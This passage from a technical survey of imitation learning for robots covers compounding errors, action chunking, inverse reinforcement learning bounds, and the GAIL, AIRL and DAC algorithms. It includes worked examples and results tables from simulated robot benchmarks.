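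To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and they varied the number executed from 1 to 15. On a task that required picking up a table leg and screwing it into a table top, an intermediate number worked best with human demonstrations. With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on the two latest states, success was highest when the policy executed a single action before taking a new observation. When they added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, an intermediate number became best again. Human and scripted demonstrations differed in the same way on three other simulated tasks.

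They then tried to reduce compounding directly on the table-leg task. With only 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert that ignored the past, executing four actions at a time was still best, which suggests that compounding matters when data are scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the preference moved only slightly towards executing fewer actions at a time. They also ran three rounds of a variant of DAgger, in which the expert took over shortly before a failure and each round added 40 corrections. This shifted the preference slightly when the expert ignored the past, but had no noticeable effect when it didn't.

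These tests measure which execution length works best, so they do not show that compounding is harmless. The corrections also fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, which occur with both short and long chunks. Zeng and colleagues ran the direct comparison on only one task. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from chunking even with an expert that ignored the past, and Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The clones had little training data, and the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, so keeping only its successful attempts could have made the remaining demonstrations depend on the past.

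A policy given more frames can behave consistently without executing long runs of actions between observations. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, executing six actions at a time was best for policies given two frames, while one or two actions were best for those given 16 or 20. Peak success differed little in the largest comparison, which used 1,000 demonstrations from the script that included pauses. Policies given 12 to 20 frames and executing fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2%, against 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, going from two frames to eight reduced the best execution length from eight actions to two and raised the success rate, though each rate came from only 20 trials.

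### Demonstrations that include deviations

If the system is unstable without the expert, the demonstrations have to contain more information, because neither chunking nor a longer memory can guarantee success. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction, the policies are smooth and the expert keeps the system stable. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations with x slightly above or below zero would show which reaction is right.

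Engineers can create this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions before the robot carries them out. In the method that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the recording keeps the action the expert originally chose. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the expert's next action demonstrates a correction. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, the ratio of the clone's squared error in control to its squared error on the demonstrations then grows at most linearly with the horizon. Unlike DAgger, the method collects all its data before training and never puts the learner in control during collection.

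Noisy demonstrations alone can follow a different average path from undisturbed ones, so the method mixes both kinds. The label must also be the action the expert intended, without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, where each of the six parts of an action lies between −1 and 1, noise of about 0.4 per part improved the clone when the labels were clean but was catastrophic when they included the noise. With clean labels, the clone did about as well as one trained with DAgger. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, where a random finger movement could presumably make the robot drop the object and end the demonstration.

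## Why optimising a learned reward can prevent compounding

Action chunking and noisy demonstrations still train a policy to match recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead lets the learner control the robot and compares the total reward of its attempts with that of the expert's. A mistake that ruins the next 50 steps then counts 50 times, whereas the behavioural cloning loss counts it at most once. Because nobody has specified the true reward, the comparison has to hold for every reward that might be the true one.

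### A game between a policy and a reward

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, express this idea as a game. The learner picks a policy π. Its opponent, which is also part of the training algorithm, picks a reward function f from a fixed class F, looking for the one under which the learner trails the expert most. The opponent's score is the average gap per step,

G(π, f) = ( J_f(π*) − J_f(π) ) / H,

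where J_f is the expected return under f and π* is the expert's policy. Training looks for the policy that keeps the opponent's best score as low as possible. A perfect copy of the expert would hold it at zero. In practice, training ends with some policy π̂ against which the opponent can still score up to ε_r.

The bound on the performance gap takes one line. Suppose that F contains the true reward. The opponent could have picked it, so the gap under the true reward is no larger than the gap under the opponent's best choice:

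J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ max over f in F of ( J_f(π*) − J_f(π̂) ) ≤ ε_r · H.

For a fixed ε_r, doubling the horizon only doubles the bound. (Swamy and colleagues write 2εH because their opponent picks from rewards scaled down by half.) The bound depends only on the game, so it holds for any algorithm that finds such a policy. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the bound only limits how much worse the learner does than the expert.

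If F contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the opponent's best choice is to set f to 1 on the state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner, and to 0 on all the others. This maximises the gap in expected return, which weights each pair's reward by its entry in the occupancy measure. In the block-stacking task, a learner that lifts the blue block and never puts it down spends too few steps with the block resting on the green one. The opponent rewards those steps, and the learner can only close the gap by finishing the stack.

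### The same game without practice

Swamy and colleagues describe cloning as a game of the same kind. An algorithm that has only recordings can't observe which states the learner reaches. It can only check what the learner would do in the expert's states. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the performance gap in these terms:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E[ Σ_t ( Q_t(s_t, a_t) − Q_t(s_t, π̂(s_t)) ) ].

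The average runs over the expert's attempts, and Q is the learner's action-value function. Each term measures how much the learner would gain by taking the expert's action for one step and then continuing on its own. The opponent now picks a candidate for Q instead of a reward. Q adds up the rewards of all remaining steps, so it can be as large as H, whereas a reward is at most 1. This difference produces the extra factor of H.

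DAgger belongs to a third version of the game, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. The table gives the bounds in the notation used so far, omitting constant factors. In each row, ε is the best score the opponent can get once its functions are rescaled to about the size of a reward, and μ is the recoverability parameter.

| What the opponent picks | States in which it compares actions | What the algorithm needs besides demonstrations | Bound on the performance gap |
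|---|---|---|---|
| A reward | The learner's and the expert's | Practice in the environment | εH |
| The learner's action-value function | The expert's | Nothing | εH² |
| The expert's action-value function | The learner's | Practice and an expert who answers queries | μεH |

Swamy and colleagues show that the bounds εH and εH² are the best possible, using a task in which one wrong step sends the learner over a cliff with no way back. Because ε measures something different in each row of the table, the table does not by itself show that a learned reward removes a factor of H without further help from the expert.

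### Action error and reward gap

If the off-track vehicle never returns to the track, it loses 4.9 of 100 steps on average, or 0.049 per step. Over 200 steps it loses 18.8, or 0.094 per step. The action error is 0.001 in both cases, but the reward gap ε_r nearly doubles, so the total loss, which is ε_r times the number of steps, still grows quadratically.

So the linear bound doesn't remove compounding by itself. Until training removes it, the compounding is inside ε_r.

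Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, show where the two factors of the horizon come from when rewards are discounted and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. They compare the shares of time that two policies spend on each state-action pair. If the learner's choice of action differs from the expert's by δ on average in the expert's states, these shares differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). For rewards between −1 and 1, the difference in expected return is then at most 2/(1 − γ) times the difference in shares. Cloning limits δ, so its bound contains both factors. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy to match the shares, so its bound contains only one. In their summary of the known bounds, they note that the error measures differ between methods.

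A small ε_r is easier to reach if the robot can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the vehicle can get back onto the track in one step. Even if its steering error stays at 0.001, a learner that practises can learn to return after each mistake. It then loses 0.001 per step, however long the horizon. The demonstrations don't need to include any returns, because any reward for being on the track makes returning worthwhile.

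If the vehicle can never return, only better steering can reduce the reward gap. A gap of 0.001 per step allows only about one wrong turn in 50,000 steps when H is 100, and one in 100,000 when H is 200 (arithmetic from the same formula). Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that, on some tasks with a recoverability parameter of order H, a constant action error κ produces a total reward gap on the order of κH². Keeping the gap per step constant therefore requires an action error that shrinks in proportion to 1/H. They conclude that neither learned rewards nor expert labels reliably avoid compounding on such tasks.

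Practice on a learned reward should therefore help most when recovery is possible but missing from the demonstrations. For example, a robot arm could learn to pick up a block that slips out of the gripper and stays on the tray, but not one that falls to the floor, out of its reach.

### What the bound assumes

The opponent's score includes the learner's expected return J_f(π̂), which depends on the states the learner reaches, so the algorithm has to run the policy on the robot or in an accurate simulator to measure it. An algorithm with only recordings and no model of the dynamics cannot measure this return, and it is subject to the exponential lower bound for continuous actions. A simulator with the wrong friction causes a milder version of this problem, because a small ε_r in the simulator is only weak evidence that the gap on the real arm is small.

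The class F must also contain the true reward. If F contains only an approximation with an error of at most η for every state-action pair, the bound grows by 2ηH, because the error can affect both the expert's return and the learner's. If no reward in F is close to the true one, a small ε_r does not guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as the expert, just as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee fails without the "blue on green" feature.

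Sometimes the recordings omit something the reward depends on. For example, a person may know which of three blocks to stack, but the recorded state doesn't include this instruction. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) explains that the learner then can't play the game directly, because it can't evaluate functions that depend on the hidden context.

The algorithm also needs enough demonstrations. It estimates the expert's expected return under f from the average over N recordings, so a learner that matches the recordings also matches their chance variation. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. An attempt lasts one step and starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. Of ten demonstrations, four start in s₁ and six in s₂, and the expert always takes the right action. A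 policy that errs 20% of the time in s₁ takes the right action there in 40% of all attempts, exactly as often as in the recordings. Adding up the absolute differences from the recordings over all state-action pairs gives 0.2 for both this policy and the expert's own. The game therefore gives the two policies the same score, although the first loses 0.1 per attempt on average and a clone would get every action right.

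If there are |S| states and F contains every reward between 0 and 1, the general bound on the performance gap is of order H√(|S|/N). A smaller class of rewards needs less data. For Abbeel and Ng's method with k known features, the error depends on k instead of |S| and falls roughly as √(k log k / N). But a class with few features is more likely to leave out the true reward.

Finally, training has to succeed for both players. If the policy search stops early, the remaining gap becomes part of ε_r, and this search can be much harder than fitting actions to states. A weak opponent is a less visible problem. If it fails to find the reward that best separates the learner from the expert, the measured gap is small even though the learner still performs much worse than the expert.

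### How much knowledge of the dynamics helps

The worst-case limit of order |S|H²/N from Rajaraman and colleagues holds even when the learner can query the expert, but it assumes that the learner knows nothing about the dynamics beyond what it observes in N attempts. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner usually makes far more practice attempts than there are demonstrations, so it can learn where actions lead without further help from the expert.

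Rajaraman and colleagues also studied the ideal case, in which the learner knows the dynamics exactly and the expert is deterministic. Their algorithm, Mimic-MD, reduces the expected loss to the order of

min( H√(|S|/N), |S|H^1.5/N ).

With N = |S|H demonstrations, the rate for cloning is H, which is no guarantee because H is the largest possible loss. The rate for Mimic-MD is √H. For a horizon of 100, ignoring constants, the rates are 100 steps for cloning and 10 for Mimic-MD.

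Mimic-MD divides the demonstrations into two halves. In every state that appears in the first half at a given time step, the policy copies the expert. Demonstrations in the second half occasionally reach states that the first half didn't cover, and the algorithm records how often each state-action pair occurs from that point on. It then chooses the policy's remaining actions to match these frequencies as closely as possible. It needs the dynamics to calculate where each candidate policy would go. This method is more accurate than matching all the frequencies because it relies on estimates only for the small share of attempts that leave the covered states.

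Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the factor H^1.5 for all tasks with three or more states. They also explain that the dynamics matter because, to avoid the quadratic loss, the learner must undo earlier mistakes, which requires knowing which actions lead back to the expert's path.

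These rates are compatible with the linear bound ε_r · H, which takes ε_r as given. When demonstrations are limited, ε_r comes at least partly from estimation error. In Mimic-MD's guarantee, ε_r is of order √(|S|/N), which doesn't depend on the horizon, or of order |S|√H/N, which falls faster with more data but grows with the horizon.

The 2021 paper also examines what happens if the expert is assumed to be optimal for the true reward, which the matching argument doesn't require. This assumption rules out every reward under which some other policy would beat the expert. For tasks with three states and a reward only at the last step, a learner that knows the dynamics can then reach a loss of order 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, at any horizon. Without the assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of order √H/N or better with high probability. If the dynamics are unknown, assuming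 an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

### Learning from a single demonstration

Worst-case rates can be far too pessimistic. Xu, Li and colleagues used a single demonstration to train policies for Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward without falling. They compared cloning with TV-AIL, a form of adversarial imitation learning that minimises the total difference between the learner's visit frequencies and those in the demonstration. The table gives the average performance gap over five runs. A negative gap means the learner did slightly better than the expert.

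| Horizon H | Cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 571 | −5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

At 100 steps, the two results are too close to rank the methods, given their spread. At longer horizons, cloning fell far behind while TV-AIL stayed close to the expert. With ten demonstrations at a horizon of 1,000, cloning's gap fell to 1,397, which was still far larger than TV-AIL's gap with one demonstration. Swamy and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern with their reward-matching method. Cloning matched the expert on both of their simulated robots once it had enough demonstrations, but on HalfCheetah the reward-matching method needed far fewer.

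Xu and colleagues explain the Hopper result with a simplified model. In every good state, one right action leads to a good state, and any other action leads to a bad state with no way out, much like a fall. Their example has two steps, two good states s₁ and s₂, and a bad state b. Each attempt starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the right action leads to either one with equal probability. The two demonstrations both start in s₁. One stays in s₁ and the other moves to s₂, so neither shows what to do in s₂ at the first step.

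A clone chooses at random there and goes wrong in a quarter of all attempts. Each mistake loses both steps' rewards, so the performance gap is 0.5. For TV-AIL, let β be the probability that the policy takes the right action in s₂ at the first step, and assume that it acts correctly in the states the demonstrations cover.

1. At the first step, the learner starts in s₂ half the time and the recordings never do. This adds 1 to the total difference in frequencies, whatever β is.
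2. At the second step, the learner is in b with probability 0.5(1 − β) and in each good state with probability 0.25(1 + β). The recordings show 0 for b and 0.5 for each good state. The differences add up to 1 − β.
3. The total is 2 − β, which is smallest when β is 1.

TV-AIL therefore picks the right action in b, even though the expert is never in b and so gives no demonstration there. It infers the right action from the following step, whereas the cloning loss has no term that uses the following step to evaluate the action in b.

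In the general model, this reasoning determines the right action in every good state at every step except the last, which has no later step to provide evidence. The expected performance gap is at most of order min(1, √(|S|/N)), regardless of the horizon. In a simulation with 20 states, one demonstration and a horizon of 1,000, the gap was 998.9 for cloning and 0.7 for TV-AIL. TV-AIL's gap was still 0.7 when the horizon was doubled to 2,000.

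In this simulation, the single recording was a very poor estimate of the expert's visit frequencies, with a total difference of about 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. The general bound H√(|S|/N) is therefore useless here, and only the structure of the task explains the small gap. The proof assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. On Hopper, the learner instead estimated its own visit frequencies by practising, and Xu and colleagues expect similar behaviour if those estimates are accurate.

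They also describe tasks where later steps provide no evidence, because an attempt stays in its starting state whatever the learner does. Only the right action earns a reward. Matching frequencies then becomes H separate problems, each with the weakness of the ten-demonstration example, and the worst-case gap is of order H√(|S|/N). Cloning does better, with a gap of at most order H|S|/N, because a clone can err only if the attempt starts in a state missing from the demonstrations.

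Manipulation tasks probably fall between these extremes. Dropping a block changes every later state, which gives the learner evidence. Closing the gripper slightly too far may not change the recorded state until much later, if at all.

### When inverse reinforcement learning reduces to cloning

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for one class of rewards, inverse reinforcement learning gives exactly the same result as cloning. They study the entropy-regularised version, in which the policy earns a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is β times the entropy of its action probabilities, added up over the attempt. (This β is a fixed positive weight, unrelated to the probability in the previous example.) The algorithm chooses the reward r that minimises

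max over π of ( J_r(π) + β · entropy(π) ) − average return of the demonstrations under r.

In other words, it looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best possible policy.

Now take any class of policies p that an engineer might use for cloning, and turn each one into a reward by setting r(s, a) = β log p(a|s). An action that p chooses with probability 0.9 earns about −0.1β, and one that p chooses with probability 0.1 earns about −2.3β. Under this reward, the sum of return and bonus for any policy π is

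−β · E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ p(·|s_t) ) ],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p itself, and the maximum is zero. Only the average return of the demonstrations remains, so the algorithm minimises

−β · average of Σ_t log p(a_t|s_t).

This is β times the logarithmic loss of cloning. The two methods choose the same policy for any dynamics and any number of demonstrations, provided the logarithms stay bounded. Practice adds nothing, because p is the best response to its own reward whatever states its actions lead to. In a state that no demonstration covers, the reward only reflects what p already does there.

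Other reward classes behave differently because the best policy then depends on the dynamics. A reward for having the blue block on the green one has no term for picking up a dropped block. Picking it up is the best action only because the block won't otherwise end up on the green one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that inverse reinforcement learning is still a form of maximum likelihood in this case, but restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. The equivalence always holds with unlimited data. With a finite number of demonstrations, it is exact if the dynamics are deterministic, but random dynamics add a term that depends on chance events in the recordings.

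Rajaraman and colleagues observed that all policies that copy the demonstrations perfectly have the same likelihood, whatever they do in other states, so likelihood alone can't distinguish them. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features can rule out many of these policies, because they aren't optimal for any choice of weights. For example, a policy that stacks a block as the expert does but ignores it once it has slipped may fit the demonstrations perfectly and still perform poorly under every reward that explains them.

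For rewards with d features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's attempts and the learner's falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They assume deterministic dynamics and an expert whose policy is optimal, including the entropy bonus, for some reward in the class. Foster and colleagues had obtained the same rate for cloning when d features describe the policy itself. Leaving computation aside, a learned reward is therefore preferable when the goal is simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, and cloning is preferable when the behaviour is simpler. Stacking seems to favour a learned reward, since "blue on green" is much shorter than a description of every possible grasp. The result is purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call for experiments to test how it applies to practical problems.

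Learning a reward instead of a policy therefore brings no advantage by itself. An algorithm that neither restricts the reward nor learns anything about the consequences of actions has no information that a clone lacks. In TV-AIL, the opponent can choose any function between −1 and 1, so the method's success with one demonstration must come from knowledge of the dynamics, which the learner can use to predict that a wrong action leads to states the expert never visits. A narrower reward class can contribute more, but the learner still needs the dynamics to work out how to reach a goal from states that the demonstrations don't cover.

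## How the reward and the policy are trained together

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations, so an algorithm needs a way to choose among them. It also needs a rule for how long to train the policy between reward updates. The main algorithms since 2004 differ mostly in these two respects.

### From feature totals to the probability of an attempt

Abbeel and Ng made the choice of reward unimportant by matching the expert's feature totals. If the weights w have length at most 1, the expert's largest possible lead is the distance between the two sets of totals, as Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out. The objective is therefore

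minimise over π: max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of w · (μ(π*) − μ(π)) = ‖μ(π*) − μ(π)‖,

where μ(π) is the vector of feature totals. Very different policies can have the same totals. An expert that always finishes the stack at step 60 of 100 has the block in place for 40 steps. A policy that finishes at step 20 in half of its attempts and never in the others also averages 40.

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) gave every possible attempt a probability instead. In their maximum-entropy model, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, restate in terms of costs, an attempt τ with total reward R(τ) has the probability

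p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible attempts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (If the dynamics are random, the probabilities of the chance events enter the formula too.) Each extra unit of reward makes an attempt about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, by maximising

average of R(τ) over the demonstrations − log Z.

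Suppose only four attempts are possible and one of them stacks the block. A reward of zero everywhere gives each attempt a probability of 25%, which poorly explains an expert who nearly always succeeds. A reward of 3 for stacking raises the probability of success to 87%, and it fits best if 87% of the demonstrations succeed. The model thus rules out the zero reward and treats the expert's occasional failures as noise.

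If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best weights make the model's expected feature totals equal the totals in the demonstrations. The model therefore still matches features, but it also specifies one distribution among those that match. For deterministic dynamics, log Z is the highest attainable sum of return and entropy, so this is the entropy-regularised problem that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied, with β = 1.

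Finn and colleagues say that much ambiguity remains, and that many earlier methods handled it with detailed, hand-designed features. Z is also hard to compute. Ziebart's group computed it exactly with dynamic programming, which is practical only in small, discrete environments.

### Guided cost learning

Finn and colleagues wanted to learn rewards for real robot arms, whose states are continuous and whose dynamics nobody knows exactly. They represented the reward by a neural network that takes the robot's state directly as input, and they estimated Z from sampled attempts:

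Z ≈ average over the samples of exp(R(τ)) / q(τ).

Here q(τ) is the probability that the robot's controller produced the attempt. Dividing by it stops frequent attempts from counting too much. The objective is the same as before, with this estimate in place of the exact Z.

The estimate is poor if the controller rarely produces the attempts with high reward, since these contribute most to Z. The ideal controller would produce each attempt with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), and training a policy on the current reward with an entropy bonus moves it towards this distribution. The same attempts can therefore improve the policy and correct the reward.

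Earlier algorithms solved a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Guided cost learning instead updates the reward after each small improvement of the controller, using all the attempts collected so far. To improve the controller, it fits simple linear models of the dynamics to the latest attempts and limits how much the controller can change in each round. This limit also keeps the controller from adapting too closely to a bad early reward.

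Finn and colleagues had to include demonstrations among the samples when they trained on small batches. Without them, the objective often grew without limit. This makes sense, because training can then keep raising the reward of the demonstrations while the estimate of Z barely changes.

They tested the method in simulation and on two real manipulation tasks, using human demonstrations and no hand-designed features. In one task, a PR2 robot learned to place a dish gently in a plate rack. They reported substantial improvements over earlier methods. They also noted that a few demonstrations may not be enough to learn a reward that works everywhere, in which case one can still use the controller trained alongside it.

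### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. But in a large environment, a finite set of recordings lacks nearly every state-action pair, and a policy that matched the recordings exactly would never visit the missing pairs.

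Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a softer comparison. A classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state-action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention, in which D is the probability that it came from the learner.) The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λ · entropy(π),

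where λ is the weight of an optional bonus for random behaviour. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence is zero only if they are identical. The discriminator plays the part of the opponent in the game that bounds the performance gap.

Santana presents GAIL as one of three foundational methods of imitation learning, beside behaviour cloning and DAgger. The training loop is as follows.

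1. Engineers collect the demonstrations and set up the policy and the discriminator as neural networks with random weights.
2. The current policy controls the robot for a batch of attempts, and the computer records every state-action pair.
3. A training step adjusts the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
4. The updated discriminator gives each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
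5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions more likely if high total rewards followed them. It changes the policy only slightly, because the estimates are noisy.
6. The loop returns to step 2 with the new policy and runs for a fixed number of rounds.

For most of their simulated robots, Ho and Ermon used 500 rounds of 50,000 pairs each, or 25 million steps of practice.

### The reward as a ratio of visits

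Write ρ* for the expert's occupancy measure and ρ for the learner's. A single state-action pair contributes

ρ*(s, a) log D + ρ(s, a) log(1 − D)

to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ*/D = ρ/(1 − D), so the ideal discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ*(s, a) / ( ρ*(s, a) + ρ(s, a) ).

It follows that D/(1 − D) = ρ*/ρ, and therefore

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = log( ρ*(s, a) / ρ(s, a) ).

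A reward of this form is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the learner goes more often. For a rough example, we can treat all the steps with the blue block on the green one as a single pair. The expert spends 40 steps there per attempt. While the learner spends only 10, D is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Once the learner also spends 40, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0. If the learner spends 60, the reward falls to −0.4, although the true reward for a stacked block hasn't changed.

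The learned reward therefore depends on what the learner currently does. When imitation succeeds completely, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the reward is the same everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. A new robot arm trained from scratch on a discriminator saved at that point would get no more reward for stacking the block than for throwing it away.

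Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem. If the learner already lifts the block as often as the expert but rarely releases it on the green one, the discriminator gives a high reward for releasing it there and almost none for lifting it. That reward suits this learner but would give little help to a new policy that still has to learn to lift the block.

### Separating the reward from the policy

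Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) so that a usable reward remains when training ends. They give the discriminator the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) ).

Training adjusts only the function f, while the computer fills in π(a|s), the probability that the current policy gives to the action. The discriminator still minimises the usual classification error, and the policy still trains on log D − log(1 − D), which now works out as

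f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The second term, added up over an attempt, is an entropy bonus, so the policy solves the maximum-entropy problem with f as its reward. When D reaches 0.5 everywhere, exp(f) must equal the expert's action probabilities, so f = log π*(a|s). f therefore still varies with the state and action, even though D is constant.

However, this f is the same reward under which inverse reinforcement learning reduces to cloning. It scores each action by how likely the expert was to choose it and contains no separate description of the goal.

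The reason is an ambiguity that the maximum-entropy model does not resolve. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the discounted sum over an attempt, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s). Apart from a term at the very end, only −Φ(s₁) remains, and the policy can't influence the starting state. Demonstrations of the optimal policy are therefore not enough to determine which Φ is right.

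Fu and colleagues gave this part of the reward its own network h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

They proved that when g depends only on the state, it recovers the true reward up to a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment's transitions connect its states closely enough. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, g recovered the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, the result was again a score for the expert's actions. A reward that depends only on states is meant to remain valid when the dynamics change.

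The extra structure made little difference to imitation in an unchanged environment. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL with an unrestricted g scored 1,239 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840, against 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the expert. Making g depend only on the state lowered AIRL's HalfCheetah score to 892. Fu and colleagues did not include cloning in this comparison.

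### Rewards that favour longer or shorter attempts

Recovering a reward "up to a constant" is enough if all attempts have the same length H, because adding 1 to the reward of every step adds H to every policy's return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But many attempts end when the robot succeeds or fails, and the usual software then stops adding rewards, as if every later step earned zero. Adding a positive constant to each step's reward then favours longer attempts, and adding a negative one favours shorter attempts.

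Suppose that a discriminator returns 0.5 for every pair. One policy finishes the task at step 20, which ends the attempt, and another hovers near the goal until step 100. Without discounting, each policy's total reward is the sum of its rewards at each step.

| Reward formula | Reward per step | Finishing at step 20 | Hovering to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 13.9 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.69 | −13.9 | −69.3 |
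| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the robot can collect more reward by not finishing. With log D, which is always negative, the robot does better by ending the attempt, even by dropping the block if that ends it. The sum of the two, log D − log(1 − D), is negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner and D is low, even though it looks neutral in the table. At D = 0.1 the reward is about −2.2 per step, so the robot again does better by ending the attempt at once.

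*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that a well-trained discriminator can have the same problem. In its example, the expert goes from state s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. The learner goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again and then to the goal. For these two behaviours, the ideal D is 0.5 for the step from s₁ to s₂, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the reward −log(1 − D), natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The detour's return is higher because the step back, which earns no reward itself, lets the learner collect the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂ a second time.

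The same bias can make a method look better than it is. In Hopper, an attempt ends when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5, which rewarded the policy simply for staying upright. Without using any demonstrations, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and higher than their cloned policy's.

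### The absorbing-state correction

Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns a reward for what happens after an attempt ends. When the robot reaches a final state, it moves to an artificial *absorbing state* and stays there whatever it does. In this state, the networks' ordinary inputs are 0 and an extra input is 1. The extra input is 0 in all other states. DAC adds the absorbing state to both the expert's and the learner's recordings, so the discriminator can assign it a reward like any other state.

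If the expert finishes and the learner only hovers, the absorbing state appears only in the expert's data. D rises towards 1 in that state, which increases the reward for finishing. If D is 0.5 everywhere, the policy that finishes at step 20 now also earns 0.69 for each of the 80 remaining steps. Its total is 69.3, the same as for the policy that hovers. With discounting, a constant reward r_abs in the absorbing state adds γ · r_abs / (1 − γ) to the value of the final step. Inserting this sum directly made training much less stable, so DAC learns it from recorded transitions as part of the value estimate.

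Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no correction, the arm failed completely, whereas DAC quickly learned to imitate the expert. The reward formula may explain part of this difference, since DAC's published procedure uses log D − log(1 − D). They also compared training with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state using an AIRL discriminator, and concluded that the correction is needed there too.

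DAC also reuses old attempts instead of discarding them after each round, which on average cut the required practice to about a tenth. Its discriminator maximises

E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_buffer[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

where the buffer holds pairs from all the policies so far. The ideal reward is then the log ratio of the expert's visits to those in the buffer. A current policy that matches the expert perfectly may therefore still see a reward that isn't flat, because the buffer contains its earlier failures. Weighting the old pairs could correct for this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without them.

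### Early comparisons with cloning

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The table gives average true returns for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations on five simulated robots.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
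|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
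| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
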